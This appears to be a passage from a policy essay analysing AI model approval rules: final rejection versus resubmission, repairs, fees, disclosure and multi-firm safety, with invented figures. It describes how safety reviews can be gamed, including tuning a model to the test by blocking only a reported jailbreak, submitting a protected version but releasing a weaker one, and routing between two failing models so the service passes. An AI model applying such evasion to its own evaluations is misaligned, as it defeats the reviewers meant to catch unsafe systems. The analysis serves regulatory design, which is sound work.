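| The company may ask only once, and the reviewer has not committed to a standard | At the break-even point | Latest |
| The reviewer can keep asking for more research | Well above the break-even point | Earliest |
| The reviewer commits to a standard before research starts | Between the two | Between the two |

A company that may apply for approval only once stops testing as soon as its evidence is enough for the reviewer to prefer approval to rejection. Approve-or-reject review can therefore produce quite weak evidence, unless the reviewer has announced a stricter standard and keeps to it.

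When requests are open-ended, the reviewer always has a reason to ask for a little more research, because the company pays for it. Companies expect this and abandon some products that would have turned out well. Committing in advance to a somewhat lower standard persuades companies with poor early results to continue, which benefits both sides. This supports publishing a pass mark, which the American federal review of GPT-5.6 lacked.

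If research were free and delay harmless, a reviewer who committed to a standard would make no errors. But Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society does better under the single request, because companies abandon fewer good products. Their calculation counts the company's profit as a social benefit. It also requires a figure for the harm from a bad approval, which nobody has for the worst AI risks.

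### Keeping a developer testing

A fixed standard can lead a company to stop testing after a few bad results. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, shows that the reviewer can do better by lowering the standard just enough to keep the company testing each time it is about to quit. The reviewer does not raise the standard again if results improve. If the evidence becomes bad enough, the reviewer rejects the product.

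As a result, products approved after long testing are more likely to be bad than those approved quickly. That risk may be worth accepting to learn more about a drug. It is much harder to justify for an AI model that could cause a catastrophe, because greater harm raises the reviewer's break-even point and leaves less room to lower the standard.

McClellan also considers a company that starts out knowing more than the reviewer. The reviewer may then offer a fast track with a low initial standard to companies that claim to have a strong product. If the evidence falls to a set level, the company leaves the fast track and faces a higher standard, but can continue testing. A company with a weak product has less reason to claim it is strong, because it is more likely to end up facing the higher standard. A reviewer of AI models could similarly offer a short review, with any failure leading to a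 longer and stricter one.

Regulators sometimes also keep a company testing by letting it sell a drug on preliminary evidence while it runs a final trial. In *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025) study when regulators should do this if only the company knows what the trial will cost. If the trial is probably cheap, the regulator should allow early sales only for drugs that already look good enough. If the cost might deter the company from running the trial, the regulator can offer some early sales, a lower final standard, or both.

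Lowering the final standard always does some harm, because the regulator will approve more drugs that don't work. Allowing early sales of a promising drug may not harm society, but it gives the company a reason to delay bad news. Xu and colleagues note that the FDA now requires companies to start the final trial before it grants conditional approval.

A staged release of an AI model works in much the same way, because the developer can earn money from selected customers while testing continues. But a drug's early users bear most of the risk themselves, whereas a customer with a dangerous AI model can harm other people. Staging also stops working once a developer publishes the weights.

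### What a second submission lets through

None of these theories models a company that repairs its product between submissions, as AI developers often do. The following example adds repair and uses only invented figures.

A hypothetical test passes 10% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones. If developers submit 1,000 unsafe models once each, 100 pass and 900 fail.

If developers resubmit failed models unchanged, and each test is independent of the last, some unsafe models will pass by luck. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each test, its chance of failing five times is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of unsafe models get through within five attempts. This is realistic, because a model that fails on one sample of test questions may pass on another (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*).

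Now suppose the developers of the 900 failed models each try one repair, which works 60% of the time:

1. The repair makes 540 models safe and leaves 360 unsafe.
2. Of the 540 safe models, 95% pass the second test, so developers release 513.
3. Of the 360 unsafe models, 10% pass, so developers release 36.
4. Together with the 100 that passed the first time, they release 136 unsafe models, or 13.6%.

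A failed repair may still raise the score if the developer tuned it to the test, for example by blocking only the reported jailbreak. If half of the 360 unsafe models now pass, developers release 180 of them instead of 36, and the total rises to 280.

| What happens after a failure | Released unsafe | Made safe and released |
|---|---|---|
| No second submission | 10% | 0% |
| Up to four unchanged resubmissions | 41% | 0% |
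| One repair and resubmission | 13.6% | 51.3% |
| One repair, with failed repairs tuned to the test | 28% | 51.3% |

An honest repair round raises the share of unsafe releases by 3.6 percentage points and makes about half of the models safe. Tuning raises that share by another 14.4 points without making any more models safe.

### Effort before the first submission

The table holds the models fixed, but the chance of a second submission may affect how much work developers do before the first. Suppose release is worth V to a developer, and the developer can guarantee that its model is safe by spending c before the first submission. If it doesn't spend c, the model is unsafe.

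When rejection is final, a safe model passes 95% of the time, so the developer's expected gain is 0.95V − c. An unsafe model passes 10% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.10V. The developer therefore gains from doing the safety work if its cost, c, is below **0.85V**.

Now allow one resubmission. A repair costs 0.1V, and the delay reduces the value of release to 0.9V.

1. A model that goes through repair passes with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61.
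2. The second attempt is therefore worth 0.61 × 0.9V − 0.1V = 0.449V.
3. A developer that skips the safety work expects 0.10V + 0.90 × 0.449V, or about 0.504V.
4. A developer that does the work will pass at once or, if it fails by mistake, resubmit the same model without a repair. It expects 0.95V + 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.9V − c, or about 0.993V − c.
5. The work pays if c is below 0.993V − 0.504V, or about **0.49V**.

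If release is worth $1 billion, the most a developer would spend on safety beforehand falls from $850 million to about $490 million. If developers tune failed repairs to the test and half of them pass, that maximum falls further, to about $360 million.

Which design is safer therefore depends on the cost of safety work done before the review. The next table shows the combined effect of the developers' choices and the test's errors, assuming that developers make honest repairs.

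| Cost of guaranteed safety | Rejection is final | One repair and resubmission |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.49V | 0% released unsafe, 95% released safe | 0% unsafe, 99.8% safe |
| Between 0.49V and 0.85V | 0% unsafe, 95% safe | 13.6% unsafe, 51.3% safe |
| Above 0.85V | 10% unsafe, 0% safe | 13.6% unsafe, 51.3% safe |

If safety work costs little, developers do it under either design, and a second submission allows most of the safe models that fail by mistake to pass. At moderate costs, making rejection final works much better, because developers then do work that they would otherwise leave until after a failure. At the highest costs, developers initially skip the work under both designs. Allowing revision then makes many models safe but also leads to the release of a few more unsafe ones, which may be too many if a single one could kill thousands of people.

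The threat of final rejection probably does more to remove some AI faults than others. A developer can strengthen a classifier before review with modest effort. But nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will never attack a target outside its task, so the threat may do little to remove that fault.

The advantage of approve-or-reject review in the middle row also depends on rejection setting developers back. A rejected developer that can start a new review the next week has much the same incentives as under review with revision. A long wait or an expensive new application would restore some of the pressure, but would also punish developers whose safe models were rejected by mistake.

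### Rules for resubmission

Reviewers can counter tuning by using new attacks that the developer couldn't have trained against. In the example, this should cut the tuned models' pass rate from 50% to 10% and bring unsafe releases from 28% back to 13.6%. UK AISI did something similar with GPT-5, whereas the Chinese standard lets companies train on their test questions.

Without such a rule, reviewers may not notice tuning. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which people playing researchers chose their samples strategically to win approval, much as theory predicted. The people playing evaluators departed significantly from the predictions.

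Fresh tests do not protect against developers resubmitting a model unchanged, because each new test gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. The reviewer could instead combine old and new results, or require a resubmitted model to pass two independent tests. An unsafe model would pass both only 1% of the time, and a safe one 90% of the time. With one round of honest repair, the two-test rule would reduce unsafe releases from 13.6% to 10.4%, while the share made safe and released would fall only from 51.3% to 48.7%.

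A limit on resubmissions matters most when developers change nothing or tune the model to pass the test. With no limit, every unsafe model resubmitted unchanged would eventually pass. If developers instead tried to make the models safe, and every round had the same 60% chance of success, then with unlimited rounds 84.4% of them would be released after being made safe and 15.6% while still unsafe. A strict limit would therefore block many useful repairs, though it might still encourage more work before the first submission.

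A fee can discourage bad resubmissions without forbidding good ones. A fee of 0.1V would stop a developer from resubmitting an unsafe model unchanged, which is worth only 0.10 × 0.9V = 0.09V. The developer would still resubmit a safe model that failed by mistake, which is worth 0.95 × 0.9V = 0.855V before the fee. An honest repair would still be worth 0.349V after the fee, and the most a developer would spend on safety beforehand would rise from 0.49V to about 0.57V.

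Singh and colleagues apply the same principle to market entry. In their design, a provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results, so that compliant providers expect to profit and others expect to lose money. This works only if providers respond to expected profit and know roughly how their models will perform on the tests.

The fee would have to be large. In 2004 the FDA charged $573,500 for a new drug application that included clinical data. The agency had estimated, according to a 1992 news report quoted by Carpenter and Ting, that companies might earn an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug was on sale. Under Carpenter and Ting's theory, a high fee could also make reviewers less strict, because they might take a developer's willingness to pay it as a sign of quality. The calculation above assumes that reviewers keep the same pass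 mark.

A reviewer should also know about a model's earlier failures. Suppose developers submit 1,000 safe models and 1,000 unsafe ones. On the first test, 50 safe models and 900 unsafe ones fail, so only 9.5% of the models that pass are unsafe. If developers resubmit all the failed models unchanged, about 48 safe models and 90 unsafe ones pass, so 65% of the models that pass on the second attempt are unsafe. A reviewer who didn't know about the first test would trust these models far too much.

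The developer should also disclose what it changed. If the developers of the 900 unsafe models had made honest repairs, only 6% of the models passing the second test would be unsafe, a lower share than in the first test. If they had tuned their models instead, the share would be 24%.

The theories of commitment depend on similar disclosure. Henry and Ottaviani note that their conclusions still hold if the company sees its results privately and can prove what it discloses, but only if the reviewer knows how long the research lasted. McClellan suggests that a regulator could require companies to register experiments in advance. An AI developer could register each formal safety test before running it, which would make it harder to report only the successful attempts. Informal tests during training are too numerous for this, and a rule that covered them all might discourage developers from looking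 for faults.

Finally, the reviewer should test the version that customers will use. Otherwise a developer could pass the review with a heavily protected version and release a weaker one, or make an honest configuration mistake, as happened with GPT-5.5.

The tested version should include the software that decides which model answers a request. Singh and colleagues show that a provider can sometimes pass by switching randomly between two models that would each fail. For example, a rule might require a service to refuse at least 80% of dangerous biology requests and 80% of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses 95% of the biology requests and 70% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a service that uses each half the time refuses 82.5% of both kinds and passes. An attacker could repeat a request until it reached the model that is weaker on that topic.

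Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can exclude every non-compliant provider without excluding any compliant ones only if any mixture of failing results also fails. Checklists of several requirements often violate this condition. The regulator can then use a stricter rule to keep out every non-compliant provider, but that rule will also exclude some compliant ones.

### What the example leaves out

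Competition could lead developers to do more safety work before submitting, or less. If a rival's launch made a delayed release worth only half as much, a developer would lose more by failing, and the most it would spend on safety beforehand would rise from 0.49V to 0.69V. But safety work also takes time, so competition could raise c too. Singh and colleagues leave out this interaction by assuming that one provider's outcome doesn't depend on what others do. Carpenter and Ting list competing firms among the features missing from their theory.

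The example also assumes an impartial reviewer. If a captured reviewer passed 30% of unsafe models instead of 10%, the most a developer would spend on safety would fall from 0.85V to 0.65V, even when rejection is final. Repeated private meetings about repairs could make capture more likely, but they also help the reviewer and developer fix faults.

The example assumes that releases are permanent and that the developer earns the same from an unsafe model as from a safe one. In reality, lawsuits and lost customers may make an unsafe release less attractive. *Regulation with Experimentation*, by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, studies approval in which learning continues after release and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. That setup better describes a model on the developer's own servers, while permanent release fits published weights.

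Another omission is the case where several companies contribute to one product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for customers. It finds that a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

A simple case of their theory, again with invented numbers, shows how. Each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1.0 and each company earns a profit of 0.75. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. The developer can stop adding safety, because the specialist must then supply all 0.9 to stay in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the specialist's falls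 to 0.09, and the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

If the regulator instead requires at least 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 in the final product, each company adds 0.6 and earns 0.84. Both earn more than they would without regulation because each can rely on the other to do its share. A review that covered only the businesses adapting a model could therefore lead its original developer to do less safety work. Neither a new test nor a resubmission fee for those businesses would correct that.
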